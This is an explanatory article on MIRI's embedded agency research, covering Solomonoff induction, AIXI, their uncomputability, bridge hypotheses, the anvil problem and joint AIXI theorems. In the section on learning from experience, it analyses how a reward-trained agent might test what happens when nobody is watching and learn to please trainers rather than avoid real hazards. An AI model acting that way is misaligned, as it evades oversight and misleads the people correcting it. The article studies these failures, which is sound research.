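# Embedded Agency at MIRI: Logical and Reflective Problems and Their Bearing on Friendly AI

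## Agents outside their world and agents inside it

In artificial intelligence and decision theory, an agent is anything that takes in information and chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. An embedded agent is a physical part of the environment it acts on. It is smaller than that environment, is made of the same material, and has no fixed boundary separating its inputs and outputs from the rest of the world. People are embedded agents, and so is any robot or program that runs on real hardware. But the best mathematical theories of learning and choice describe an agent that is outside its world and interacts with it only through defined inputs and outputs. Embedded agency is the name for the problems that arise when theorists drop that separation.

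There is a precise account of what it means for an agent outside its world to do well, but not for an embedded agent, even though embedded agents clearly exist and some of them do well.

### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, illustrate the contrast with two cartoon figures. One of them, Alexei, plays a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and affects it only through the controller, so for him the game is a function from button presses to pixels. He is clever enough to hold every possible game in his head and knows what each input would produce in any of them, so the only thing he may not know is which game he is playing. He never has to think about himself. Nothing in the game can alter him, and he can treat himself as an atom without parts.

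Emmy lives inside the environment that she is trying to improve. Her choice of action is itself a fact about that environment, and since she will take only one action, it is unclear what it means to say that it was better than the others. The world contains her, so it is too large for her to hold an accurate model of it in her head. She can modify herself, for better or worse. She is also made of parts, some of which may come to work against the rest.

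On Demski and Garrabrant's account, an embedded agent

- lacks well-defined input and output channels;
- is smaller than its environment;
- can reason about itself and improve itself;
- consists of parts similar to those of the environment.

"Embedded Agency" uses these four properties to sort the open problems into four groups, but it warns against treating the properties as separate difficulties. For example, an agent can improve itself only because it has parts. A world much larger than the agent may contain copies of it, and then it is no longer obvious which events in the world count as the agent's output. The paper calls agents like Alexei, which have none of the four properties, "dualistic". Other writers call them "Cartesian", after Descartes' division of mind from matter.

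The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where both of them worked, is a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, called the Singularity Institute until 2013. Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of its founders, used "friendly AI" for advanced AI whose effects are reliably good for people; later writers call such AI "aligned". MIRI's researchers held that nobody could justify much confidence in such a system while the basic theory of agents was incomplete, and from about 2013 they tried to specify what was missing. The bibliography that accompanies MIRI's *Embedded Agency* lists the main documents. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI, and the Löbian Obstacle* (2013), a draft by Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff, concerns a system's trust in its own successors. Technical reports from 2015 covered uncertainty about logical facts and reasoning about more capable successors. Another report from that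 year, *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models* (Soares 2015), is the closest to the matter of Alexei and Emmy. It set out what a theory of learning and acting would have to specify for an agent inside its world. *Logical Induction* (2016), by Garrabrant and four colleagues, gave a way to assign probabilities to mathematical statements. *Embedded Agency* itself appeared in 2018, was released as a paper in early 2019, and was substantially revised in August 2020. It regroups older questions more than it adds new ones. The lead of MIRI's agent foundations team, which the institute has since closed, described it in a comment under the illustrated version, *Embedded Agents*, as "basically a refactoring of Agent Foundations" around one central puzzle.

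### Programs, priors and updating

The theory of agents like Alexei takes its idea of a possible world from the theory of computation. A Turing machine, which Alan Turing introduced in 1936, is a simple model of a computer with a tape of unlimited length, a head that reads or writes one symbol at a time, and a finite set of rules that determine what the head does next. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011), in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction*, suggest picturing it as an ordinary computer whose memory can grow whenever a task needs more. According to the Church-Turing thesis, Turing machines can compute anything a person could compute by following a fixed procedure.

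Some Turing machines are universal, meaning that they can imitate any other Turing machine when given a description of it. The description is then a program, and its length in bits measures how much information it takes to specify the machine. A very short program can print a thousand 9s, but a program that prints a thousand random digits has to be about as long as the digits themselves. The Kolmogorov complexity of an object, usually written $K$, is the length of the shortest program that produces it.

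The other ingredient is probability. A prior is the set of probabilities that a reasoner gives to its hypotheses before it has seen the evidence in question. Bayesian updating is the rule for changing them afterwards:

$$P(h \mid e) = \frac{P(e \mid h)\,P(h)}{P(e)}$$

The new probability of a hypothesis $h$ is its old probability multiplied by the probability $h$ gave to the evidence $e$, rescaled so that the probabilities of all hypotheses still sum to one. When every hypothesis is a deterministic program, $P(e \mid h)$ is either one or zero, so updating rules out the programs that predicted the evidence incorrectly and scales up the probabilities of the rest.

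### Solomonoff's prediction problem

Ray Solomonoff published a theory of ideal prediction in 1964. Soares restates it as a problem with an explicit standard of success, the form MIRI also wanted for the embedded case. An environment feeds an agent one bit per turn. Before each bit arrives, the agent states a probability that it will be a 1. Stating this mathematically requires deciding what counts as an environment, how to score an agent's predictions in each one, and how much weight each environment gets in the total score.

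Solomonoff wanted agents that could learn arbitrarily complicated worlds, so he allowed every computable environment. In Soares's version, these environments are all the Turing machines whose output tape only moves forward.

The score is logarithmic. Let $M_t$ be the bit that environment $M$ produces on turn $t$, and let $A_t$ be the probability that agent $A$ gave to a 1. Then the agent's score in that environment is

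$$S_M(A) = \sum_t \big[\, M_t \log A_t + (1 - M_t)\log(1 - A_t) \,\big]$$

Only one of the two terms counts on each turn, so the agent's score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to what happened. With logarithms to base 2, a prediction of one half scores −1 either way. A prediction of 0.9 scores about −0.15 when it is right and −3.3 when it is wrong, and a prediction of zero for something that then happens scores minus infinity. The rule rewards an agent for reporting its honest estimate. If a bit has a 70% chance of being a 1, an agent that reports 0.7 scores −0.88 on average, one that hedges at 0.5 scores −1, and one that exaggerates to 0.9 scores −1.10.

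As for the weights, putting everything on one environment would make the best agent one that has that environment built in, which is hardly learning. A uniform distribution over infinitely many environments does not exist. Solomonoff's answer was a version of Ockham's razor. There are $2^N$ descriptions of length $N$, so any particular long description should get less than any particular short one, and the natural choice is to give each environment the weight $2^{-\langle M\rangle}$, where $\langle M\rangle$ is the number of bits that it takes to specify $M$ to some fixed universal machine. Every additional bit halves the weight. Rathmanner and Hutter offer a more concrete reading: $2^{-\text{length}}$ is the probability of hitting on that very program by flipping a coin for each bit. The complete problem is to find an agent with a high value of

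$$SI(A) = \sum_{M} 2^{-\langle M\rangle}\, S_M(A)$$

The ideal solution is Solomonoff induction. The agent uses the weights as its prior, discards every program whose output disagrees with the bits so far, and predicts the next bit according to the total weight of the remaining programs that give each value.

To illustrate, suppose only four programs exist, with lengths of 2, 3, 4 and 5 bits, so that their weights are 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32. Dividing each weight by their sum gives the starting shares in the table. The environment then produces 1, 1, 0, 1.

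| Program | Output | Length | Start | After 1 | After 11 | After 1101 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Print 0 forever | 000000… | 2 | 8/15 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat 10 | 101010… | 3 | 4/15 | 4/7 | 0 | 0 |
| Repeat 110 | 110110… | 4 | 2/15 | 2/7 | 2/3 | 1 |
| Print 11, then 0 forever | 110000… | 5 | 1/15 | 1/7 | 1/3 | 0 |

Before the first bit, three programs with a combined share of 7/15 predict a 1, so the agent gives a 1 probability 7/15. A 1 arrives, which rules out "print 0 forever", and the agent scales up the other three shares to sum to 1. For the second bit the agent gives a 1 probability 3/7, and when the 1 arrives it rules out "repeat 10". The two remaining programs both predict a 0 for the third bit, so the agent predicts it with certainty and learns nothing when it arrives. They disagree on the fourth bit, and the agent gives a 1 probability 2/3. The 1 arrives, leaving only "repeat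 110", and the agent predicts every later bit correctly.

Its total loss, the score with the sign reversed, is the negative logarithm of 7/15 × 3/7 × 1 × 2/3. The product is 2/15, which is the true program's initial share, and the loss is about 2.9 bits. Had the fourth bit been a 0, the true program would have been the five-bit one and the loss would have been 3.9 bits. Making the true program one bit longer adds one bit to the agent's total loss, no matter how long the agent keeps predicting.

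If the third bit had been 1, the toy agent would have had no hypotheses left. The real scheme avoids this, at least for computable sequences, because its list contains every program. It can also handle randomness. Demski and Garrabrant note that a program can instruct the universal machine to treat the rest of its random input as a source of noise, so the list in effect includes environments that behave randomly.

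### How well the ideal predictor does

The arithmetic of the toy example holds in general. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff induction*, gives the proof in one line. The agent's probability for a sequence is a weighted sum over all its hypotheses. It therefore cannot be smaller than any single term, and so for every hypothesis $\mu_i$ with weight $w_i$

$$\xi(x) \ge w_i\,\mu_i(x)$$

where $\xi(x)$ is the agent's probability for the sequence $x$. Taking negative logarithms, the agent's total loss exceeds that of hypothesis $i$ by at most $-\log w_i$. Against a rival predictor that takes a thousand bits to write down, the agent falls behind by at most a thousand bits, even over a billion turns.

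Solomonoff's own convergence theorem, from 1978, concerns the probabilities themselves. Suppose that some computable distribution $\mu$ generates the sequence. Write $x_{<t}$ for the bits before turn $t$. In the form that Rathmanner and Hutter give,

$$\sum_{t=1}^{\infty} \sum_{x_{1:t}} \mu(x_{<t})\big(\xi(x_t \mid x_{<t}) - \mu(x_t \mid x_{<t})\big)^2 < K(\mu)\ln 2 + O(1)$$

The left side adds up, over all turns, the squared gap between the agent's probabilities and the true ones, averaged over possible histories. Because this infinite sum is finite, its terms must shrink to zero, so the agent's predictions converge on the truth. They converge quickly if the truth is simple. For a deterministic sequence with a complexity of 100 bits, the gaps between 1 and the probability the agent gave to what actually happened add up to no more than about 69 over all turns. A similar result holds for the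 number of wrong guesses. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *On the Computability of AIXI*, report that if a predictor who knew the true distribution would make $E$ errors, Solomonoff's agent makes $E$ plus an excess that grows no faster than the square root of $E$.

Of these two guarantees, only the convergence theorem assumes that something computable generates the sequence. Sterkenburg observes that this assumption, however broad, is still one about nature. The loss bound holds on every sequence, but it guarantees only that the agent will do about as well as the best computable predictor, which may do badly. Demski and Garrabrant prefer to interpret the theory in terms of the loss bound, so that the agent assumes that all algorithms are computable but need not assume that the world is.

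The remaining arbitrary element is the choice of universal machine used to measure program length. For any string, however complicated, someone could design a machine with that string built in, so that its complexity on that machine is one bit. Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), shows that changing the machine changes the bound on prediction error only by a constant, and that the method succeeds in the long run even with a terrible choice of machine. But the constant can be arbitrarily large. Rathmanner and Hutter resort to preferring "natural" machines, which aren't built to favour particular strings, but they concede that nobody has a rigorous definition of "natural".

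### Hutter's problem: actions and rewards

In 2000 Marcus Hutter extended Solomonoff's problem from predictors, which only observe, to agents whose choices affect what happens next. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) describes the set-up as a cycle in which the environment sends the agent an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as possible.

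Their example is a guessing game. Someone tosses two 50-cent coins, and before they settle the player guesses whether zero, one or two will land heads. A correct guess wins both coins. The guesses are the actions, the fallen coins are the observation, and the reward is a dollar or nothing. With fair coins, the player should always say "one" and will win half the time. If the coins land heads more than two thirds of the time, "two" becomes the better guess, and a good player will learn this from past tosses and switch.

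The same three decisions define the general problem. Environments are again Turing machines, but they now take the agent's actions as input and compute the next observation and reward. Each environment's weight again halves with every additional bit of program length. The score is now the agent's total reward instead of its predictive accuracy.

Hutter's ideal solution to this problem is AIXI. On turn $k$, with the end of its planning horizon at turn $m$, AIXI chooses

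$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} \big[r_k + \cdots + r_m\big] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1 \ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1 r_1 \ldots o_m r_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

Here $a$, $o$ and $r$ stand for actions, observations and rewards, $U$ is the universal machine, and $\ell(q)$ is the length of program $q$. The formula is easiest to read from the right. The last sum takes one complete sequence of actions, observations and rewards and adds up the weights of all programs that would produce those observations and rewards in response to those actions. This is Solomonoff's prior again, applied to environments that react to the agent. The square bracket is the reward still to come in that sequence. The alternating sums and maxima to the left work backwards from the horizon, averaging over what the environment might send on turn $m$, choosing the best action before it, and repeating both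 steps for each earlier turn back to the present. AIXI takes the first action of the best plan.

Soares describes AIXI more loosely, as comparing fixed sequences of actions. This leaves out the alternation, and an agent of that kind would do worse. For example, an agent might have three turns and press one of two buttons on each. The left button always gives a reward of 0.5. The right button gives 0 in environment X and 1 in environment Y, and the prior probability is 2/3 for X and 1/3 for Y. The best fixed sequence is to press left three times, for a total of 1.5. But an agent that can change course can press right first to learn which environment it is in. In X, it gets nothing, switches to the left button and ends with 1. In Y, it keeps pressing right and ends with 3. The expected total is 5/3, which is more than 1.5, so AIXI presses right first. The formula has no term for curiosity,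 but the averaging makes AIXI explore whenever the expected gain from information exceeds the reward given up to get it.

In *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Hutter (2012) credits the ideas behind his theory to Epicurus, Ockham and Richard Bellman. Epicurus taught that one should keep every hypothesis that is consistent with the evidence, Ockham favoured simple hypotheses, and Bellman showed how to plan when the probabilities are known. Hutter calls the resulting theory apparently the first complete mathematical theory of rational intelligence. He points to an approximate version of AIXI that learned noughts and crosses, Pac-Man and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being told the rules.

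Legg and Hutter turned the scoring rule into a measure of intelligence. They start from an informal definition, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and arrive at

$$\Upsilon(\pi) := \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where $\pi$ is the agent, $E$ is the set of admissible environments and $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward that the agent can expect in environment $\mu$. An infinite future raises the question of how much a distant reward should count. The usual remedy is to discount later rewards at a fixed rate, but a factor of 0.95 per turn makes an agent blind to anything more than about twenty turns away, and any other factor would be just as arbitrary. Legg and Hutter instead admit only environments whose rewards can never add up to more than 1.

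On this measure Deep Blue, IBM's chess computer, scores very low because it excels only at chess, an environment with little weight, and fails in countless simpler ones. A crude agent that keeps a table of which actions have led to reward after which observations scores higher. AIXI scores highest because Legg and Hutter derived the measure from an ordering that Hutter had built to fit AIXI.

*Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that the measure depends on the choice of universal machine, and that simple environments determine almost all of the score. Nearly every environment has a complexity above 100 bits, yet performance on those hardly changes the total. The dependence on the machine is harder to dismiss here than it was for prediction. The constant it introduces becomes negligible over an infinite sequence but not in a single score, and a different machine might reverse the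 ranking of two agents.

### Why no computer can run either ideal

Solomonoff induction and AIXI are both uncomputable, not merely slow. The argument that Solomonoff induction is uncomputable goes back to Hilary Putnam's 1963 criticism of Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, and Sterkenburg gives a short version. Suppose that some computable predictor eventually succeeded on every computable sequence. We could then build a sequence by running the predictor at each turn, finding a bit to which it gives a probability of at most one half, and making that the next bit. This procedure is computable, so the sequence is too. Yet the predictor gives a probability of at most one half to every bit that occurs, so it never succeeds. Shane Legg's *Is there an Elegant Universal Theory of Prediction?* shows that, up to a constant, such a sequence need be no more complex than the predictor it defeats.

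In Solomonoff's scheme, the difficult step is crossing out programs. Some programs run forever without printing another bit. The agent ought to drop them, but no general procedure can distinguish a program that will never print again from one that will print later. A computer can still approach the right answer by running more programs for longer and revising its estimate. Leike and Hutter call quantities that can be approximated this way "limit computable". One can stop the calculation at any moment and read off a provisional value, which will eventually be close to the truth, though one never knows when. They argue that an ideal of rational agency should be at least limit computable, since otherwise it cannot guide practical work.

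Solomonoff's predictions are limit computable, but AIXI, as Hutter first defined it, is not. Two actions may have exactly the same expected reward, and although either choice is then equally good, a computer cannot establish that they are tied, even in the limit. An infinite horizon adds a second difficulty, because the original definition of expected reward is conditional on the interaction never ending. Leike and Hutter solve both problems with a limit computable agent that uses a recursive definition of value and chooses an action within a small margin of the best.

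### The size of the agent

Demski and Garrabrant support studying intractable models to understand things that tractable systems also do, so they accept that nobody can run AIXI. Their concern is how AIXI gets its results. Each environment in its sum is a single program. The agent contains all of these programs, runs each one against every course of action it could take, and relies on one of them being the real world. In their phrase, the agent consists of "a more powerful sort of stuff" than anything it reasons about.

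The agent lies outside its own list of hypotheses even when Hutter and his colleagues widen the list, as they usually do, from computable environments to those whose probabilities a program can approximate from below. Rathmanner and Hutter point out that the wider list includes the agent's own weighted sum of hypotheses. But the agent predicts the next bit by dividing one such sum by another, and in Leike and Hutter's classification, a program cannot approximate the resulting probabilities from one side. AIXI's choice of action is even harder to compute.

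None of this causes Alexei any trouble, because he is outside the game. Soares makes the same point about Solomonoff's agent, which solves the problem of learning its environment by being larger than the environment. An agent that runs as one process inside its environment cannot use that solution.

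## Learning about a world that contains the learner

An agent that runs inside its environment must infer, from its sensory data alone, what kind of universe contains it and carries out its computations. Soares calls this the naturalized induction problem. In *Naturalized Induction*, Bensinger (2020) asks for an algorithm that predicts accurately and treats itself, its data and its hypotheses as made of the same things it believes the world is made of. Solomonoff's agent does not meet this requirement because none of the worlds it considers contains its own reasoning.

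Solomonoff made his problem precise by specifying a set of environments, a score and a weighting. Soares looks for the same three things in the embedded case and finds an open question about each.

### Possible worlds, scores and simplicity

Solomonoff could test a predictor against every program. Almost none of those programs contains anything that corresponds to the predictor, so they would be a strange test for an embedded agent. One could grade an algorithm only on the Turing machines that embed it, but that requires a definition of "embed", and Soares reports that intuitions about this have been hard to formalize.

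If the definition of embedding an algorithm in a machine requires a literal copy of the algorithm's code on the machine's tape, it excludes a world in which neurons carry out the same computation. Accepting any coding of the algorithm's states into the machine's states is too permissive, because even a machine that only counts would then embed every algorithm. The counter passes through endlessly many states, so a suitable codebook can match its first state to the algorithm's first state, its second to the second, and so on. Orseau and Ring's space-time embedded intelligence avoids this difficulty by making the agent a string of bits on the environment's tape, but it needs a prior over environments from the start, so Soares thinks it sheds little light on induction.

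The set of worlds must also contain the real one. The Standard Model, the current theory of elementary particles, seems computable to any finite precision. But physics once looked Newtonian, and a system meant to go beyond its programmers' science should not have that science built in. In the discussion under *Bridge Collapse* (2014), Bensinger imagines people building such a system around 1900 and limiting its hypotheses to configurations of atoms. He doubts that anyone can formalize open-mindedness in general. Whoever builds the system has to decide what counts as a world, and the system cannot consider anything else.

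Scoring is harder because an embedded predictor can change what it is predicting. If a camera delivers one unpredictable bit per turn, an agent can do no better than give each value probability one half, for a score of −1 per turn. An agent that puts tape over the lens receives only zeros, soon predicts them with near certainty, and scores almost 0. By Solomonoff's measure, the blinded agent has learned its environment better. Soares asks whether agents should get credit for making the world easier to predict, and whether they should get credit for building new sensors, which will often make the data harder to predict. This scoring also assumes that the agent will still exist to make the next prediction. If a falling rock damages its memory on turn 50, it is unclear whether turn 51 still tests the original algorithm.

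Soares wants to keep the preference for simple worlds, but it is not obvious how to measure the simplicity of "possible realities". A short program can generate a whole universe from simple laws, but to print one observer's data, it must also specify where in that universe to look. For example, the laws might take 500 bits, and the universe might contain $2^{300}$ places where an observer could be. Specifying one of them takes about 300 more bits, and the program's weight in Solomonoff's prior is based on all 800. A 700-bit program that produces the same data without generating a universe would then get $2^{100}$ times as much weight. A prior that counted only the laws would favor the universe instead, but it would need another way to account for the observer's location, particularly if several observers have the same data. Soares expects a good formalization to clarify how a reasoner's existence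 should affect its beliefs.

For ordinary prediction, the choice of universal machine matters only up to a constant. To prove a comparable theorem for embedded agents, researchers would first have to define the worlds that the prior covers.

### The size argument

One might hope to avoid these questions by running a limited version of Solomonoff induction on an ordinary computer. Soares considers an inductor that uses only programs that are shorter than $l$ bits and run for at most $t$ steps between turns.

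Suppose the inductor considers only programs that are shorter than $l = 20$ bits and take at most $t = 1{,}000$ steps per turn. There are $2^{20}-1$ bit strings shorter than 20 bits, or about a million candidate programs, so running all of them to the limit takes about a billion steps per turn. The computer that runs them is part of the world, so a program that simulates this world in full has to reproduce that work and also needs at least a billion steps per turn. This exceeds the 1,000-step limit, so the inductor gives probability zero to the world that contains it.

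Raising the limit doesn't help. If the inductor allows a billion steps per program, it needs about a million billion steps itself. Even with a single program on the list, running it to the limit $t$ and then doing one step of bookkeeping takes more than $t$ steps.

Running time causes the trouble here, since the true program might well be shorter than 20 bits. In Bensinger's 2014 dialogue *The Problem with AIXI*, a fictional defender of AIXI called Xia objects that a brain can think about a galaxy without having a galaxy's computing power. That is true, but the brain does it by working out some consequences of its theory and leaving the rest open, while Solomonoff's agent can only use a hypothesis by running it. Soares therefore concludes that an embedded agent must be able to reason about worlds it cannot compute, which requires a theory of logical uncertainty. Logical induction was a later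 attempt at such a theory.

### What survives without the true hypothesis

Much of Bayesian theory assumes realizability, which means that the agent's prior gives the true environment some positive probability. The size argument takes this assumption away. Demski and Garrabrant point out that updating still makes sense without it if we think of hypotheses as experts and their probabilities as trust. The loss bound from the previous section still holds, because its proof doesn't require any expert to be right.

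Even with that guarantee, an agent can have very bad beliefs. Suppose an agent considers two hypotheses about a coin, that it lands heads three quarters of the time and that it lands heads one quarter of the time, and gives each a probability of 1/2. The coin is in fact fair. Every head multiplies the odds in favour of the first hypothesis by three and every tail divides them by three, so the odds depend only on the surplus of heads over tails. With five more heads than tails, they are 243 to 1. After 10,000 tosses, a surplus of about 100 in either direction is ordinary, and it puts the odds for one of the hypotheses above $10^{47}$ to 1. But the surplus of a fair coin keeps returning to zero, however long the tossing goes on, so the agent becomes almost certain of one false hypothesis, loses that certainty, and later becomes almost certain of the other.

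The learner's total loss never exceeds that of the better of its two experts by more than one bit. But each expert loses about 1.21 bits per toss on average, while someone who knew that the coin was fair would lose 1 bit.

Demski and Garrabrant list what can go wrong when realizability fails, and the coin illustrates most of it:

- The agent's beliefs oscillate forever.
- It is badly calibrated, since it usually gives probabilities near 75% or 25% to events that happen half the time.
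- Its estimate of the coin's average is wrong too.
- It may misjudge latent variables, the quantities that it infers but never observes. Here, the latent variable is which of the two biased coins it has, and neither answer is correct.

They add that an agent may also fail to identify what causes what.

An agent that only predicts can perhaps tolerate this, but one that acts may need its model to be right about more than the next bit. The known optimality results for AIXI's actions all assume realizability. One result is that AIXI gets the highest possible expected reward if the environment is drawn at random from Solomonoff's distribution, but Demski and Garrabrant call this fairly trivial because it is nearly AIXI's definition. The other is for a modified agent that uses Thompson sampling, picking a hypothesis at random according to its probability and acting as if it were true. That agent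 does well in the long run in any environment that behaves like a Turing machine with access to random bits. It is unknown whether AIXI itself does well when its prior leaves out the true environment.

### The anvil problem and bridge hypotheses

Critics of AIXI often give the example of a robot that is controlled by a computable approximation of AIXI and has an anvil within reach. The robot may drop the anvil on its own head to see what happens, because its planning formula contains no term for damage to the machine that does the calculating. All its hypotheses are programs that send it percepts, and the formula assumes that each later action will come from the same undisturbed calculation applied to a complete memory.

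Bensinger says it is hard to tell what such an agent would expect after the impact. If it has always been in a laboratory, it will probably expect to keep seeing the laboratory. If it has noticed that grit on the lens obscures its view, it might expect smashing the camera to improve the view.

Bensinger traces the mistake to how AIXI connects its data with its hypotheses. AIXI assumes, as a fixed rule, that its percepts are whatever the program prints on its output tape. He calls this rule a bridge axiom and wants to replace it with bridge hypotheses, which are uncertain, revisable claims about how the agent's internal states correspond to things in its physical model. The agent would then look for the simplest lawful universe in which its data are likely to occur, along with a simple bridge from that universe to its own experience.

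Suppose a robot's light sensor reports bright, dark, bright, dark. The lamp may be blinking and the sensor reporting it faithfully, or the lamp may be steady and the sensor reversing its reading every second. The first account needs more complicated physics but a simpler bridge from the physics to the sensor data. If its physics and bridge take 12 and 3 bits, and those of the second account take 8 and 9, the totals are 15 and 17, so the prior favours the blinking lamp by four to one. Both accounts fit every reading until somebody replaces the sensor with one that works properly. The readings then keep alternating if the lamp is blinking and stop alternating if it is steady. The bridge has to count towards the total along with the physics, because otherwise the robot could maintain that the world is a motionless pebble and attribute all the variety in its data to the bridge.

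Solomonoff's agent can handle part of this example, though Bensinger tends to understate this in his critique. Its programs can simulate a lamp and a faulty sensor together and print the resulting readings, so a program can include a bridge from the world to the percepts. But no program can include a bridge in the other direction, in which some of the simulated matter computes the agent's own beliefs and choices.

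Bensinger's alternative is also informal. Xia points out that nobody has shown that a prior over simple universes and simple bridges gives better results, and Bensinger accepts this as a reasonable worry. Demski and Garrabrant are not sure that an agent should have separate parts for introspection, physics and the link between them, and remark that nobody imagines babies learning this way. They also find it odd that each hypothesis describes the world as if from outside, and cite the philosopher Thomas Nagel's phrase "views from nowhere" to describe this.

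Another of Bensinger's posts, *Can We Do Without Bridge Hypotheses?*, considers updateless decision theory as a way around the problem. An agent that follows this theory does whatever would have seemed wisest before it observed anything, so it has no updatable hypotheses that need a bridge. Yudkowsky thought this answered one aspect of the problem. In a comment under *Solomonoff Cartesianism*, another post in the series, he listed what remained, including the prior over universes, reasoning with a map smaller than the territory, and updating without a predetermined boundary around the agent's senses. Bensinger wrote that he did not understand the theory well enough to judge.

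### Could AIXI learn this from experience?

The main reply to the anvil problem is that AIXI learns extremely well, so evidence can make up for what its prior leaves out. Xia suggests pointing a scanner at the agent's transistors and feeding the results into its percepts. The agent would then learn how its hardware works and how damage affects it. Bensinger answers that AIXI would predict the scanner's output very well but would still assume in every plan that its later choices will come from intact memories.

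Xia next suggests training the agent by having a human watch it and lower its reward whenever it lifts the anvil or walks towards a cliff. Bensinger has several objections. The agent learns what its trainers believe is dangerous, so it may discount a hazard they would not notice. It may suspect that a large reward lies at the bottom of the cliff, and small punishments do not teach it to fear an endless run of zero rewards. It may also observe that the punishments come when a hand is near the button, and a good Bayesian would then want to find out what happens near the cliff when nobody is watching.

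These objections to training are good, but most apply to any agent that learns from rewards. The commenter V_V made much the same point under *Bridge Collapse*. Learning by trial and error is dangerous wherever mistakes are irreversible, regardless of how the agent represents itself, and the remedy is either prior knowledge of the environment or supervision. People learn this way too. Bensinger cited the fact that humans don't drop anvils on their heads as evidence for a better kind of reasoning, and a reader of *The Problem with AIXI* replied that small children would if their parents didn't watch them.

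Xia proposes adding programs that halt, so that the agent can expect its experience to end. Bensinger's more specific objection is that a preference for simplicity will give such programs very little weight. A program that reproduces everything the agent has seen and then switches to endless nothing after the anvil falls is longer than one that continues as before. If the special clause adds 20 bits, the odds against the program start at about a million to one. Since the agent has never experienced its own destruction, it has no direct evidence to change those odds.

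But partial damage may give the agent indirect evidence. One of Bensinger's readers, itaibn0, asked about an AIXI agent that runs on several machines in different cities. Each time a machine is destroyed, the agent stops receiving data from that city and can no longer act there. After several losses, the rule that a destroyed machine sends no more data fits what the agent has observed, and an exception for the last machine would take extra bits to state, so the preference for short programs favours the correct conclusion. Bensinger said in the comments that if AIXI begins without a conception of death but eventually develops one, his criticism is "very wrong".

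Controlled damage might teach a single machine the same lesson, depending on how the agent treats past actions that it would not have chosen. The usual definition of AIXI leaves this open. Suppose engineers pass a current through the agent's hardware, and the agent has a reading that shows when the current is on. While it is on, a choice of "left" comes out as "right", which earns nothing. One version of AIXI takes its record of actions at face value and learns only about the effects of "right", as if a friend had taken the controller and pressed the wrong button.

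Another version ignores the record and recomputes what it would have chosen, given its percepts. In its history, it chose left, the current was on, and no reward came. Some computable program describes the effect of the current, so AIXI already has that program among its hypotheses and can come to favour it. It learns that interference with its hardware stops its choices from having their usual effects, and it can extrapolate from a brief current to a permanent one, or to an anvil, without representing its choices as products of the hardware. This defence is weak because it needs an agent that can recompute its past choices exactly, and a real machine could only approximate AIXI. If the machine later gained speed or memory, it would get different answers for old situations and might mistake its own earlier errors for interference.

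With enough experience of partial damage and careful supervision, an AIXI-like agent could learn to protect its body, so the claim that it must eventually destroy itself looks too strong. Self-improvement is a harder case. AIXI's formula takes the maximum over actions at every future turn, which assumes that all its later choices will be perfect. The formula therefore gives AIXI no reason to want a faster processor to improve those choices. Trainers could reward it for upgrading itself, but Bensinger argues that it would then learn which upgrades please the trainers. In the discussion under *Bridge Collapse*, he stressed that naturalistic reasoning covers everything useful about the physical conditions of one's own computations, and that death is only one example. Yudkowsky, also in that discussion, considered these issues central to whether an agent can modify itself stably.

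### Predicting one's own actions

Most of this dispute was argued informally, but Wyeth and Hutter (2025) proved theorems about part of it in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They studied what they call the most direct way to turn AIXI into an embedded agent, which other researchers had usually assumed, without proof, would fail.

AIXI's hypotheses predict percepts and take its actions as given from outside. Wyeth and Hutter instead put actions and percepts into one long sequence and apply Solomonoff's universal distribution $\xi_U$ to all of it, so that the same rules have to explain both. If $h_{<i}$ is the history before turn $i$, the agent's probability for a series of percepts, given a series of actions, is

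$$\xi^{U}(e_{1:t}\,\|\,a_{1:t}) = \prod_{i=1}^{t} \xi_U(e_i \mid h_{<i}\,a_i)$$

They call the agent that plans optimally with these probabilities joint AIXI.

Joint AIXI treats its own actions as evidence about the world. Suppose it considers two hypotheses equally likely. Under the first, it presses the left button with probability 0.9, and pressing either button gives a reward of 1. Under the second, it presses left with probability 0.1, and neither button gives a reward. The reward does not depend on the button under either hypothesis, so ordinary AIXI, which does not update on its actions, would expect a reward of 0.5 from either button. Joint AIXI expects 0.9 from the left button and 0.1 from the right, because pressing left is evidence for the first hypothesis. This is a form of evidential decision theory, which recommends the action that is the best evidence of a good outcome.

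The negative result concerns a very simple world, in which the agent outputs a bit and receives the same bit as its reward. Wyeth and Hutter, drawing on earlier work by Tor Lattimore, Hutter and Vaibhav Gavane, show that there is an infinite sequence of actions on which joint AIXI's predictor never settles on the copying rule. The probability it gives to the correct percept falls below some fixed number less than 1 infinitely often. The product of these probabilities therefore tends to zero, and the predictor's total loss grows without limit. On the same actions, ordinary AIXI's total loss stays bounded, because its prior includes the copying world as a hypothesis with a fixed positive weight.

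The two agents differ because ordinary AIXI's hypotheses only have to predict percepts. In the joint distribution, every hypothesis that contains the copying rule must also assign probabilities to the actions, so a hostile choice of actions can keep lowering the weight of hypotheses that contain the correct rule.

The positive result depends on a small change called Solomonoff normalization. Some programs stop printing, so the universal distribution's probabilities for the next symbol can add up to less than 1. Normalization rescales them to add up to exactly 1. Wyeth and Hutter prove that after this change, the probability of the correct percept tends to 1 in every deterministic computable world, whatever the actions, as long as the percepts never stop.

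Together, the theorems show that the original predictor learns the rule in the copying world but keeps giving weight to the possibility that the interaction will end. Rescaling only redistributes the missing probability, so the original predictor cannot have been putting much weight on the wrong bit. At a bad moment, it might give 0.6 to the correct bit, 0.001 to the wrong one, and 0.399 to the possibility that nothing more will come. Rescaling raises the probability of the correct bit to 0.998. This qualifies Bensinger's claim that death has no place among AIXI's hypotheses. In this version of the theory, an end to the interaction has a probability, though the mathematics does not link that probability to anvils in advance.

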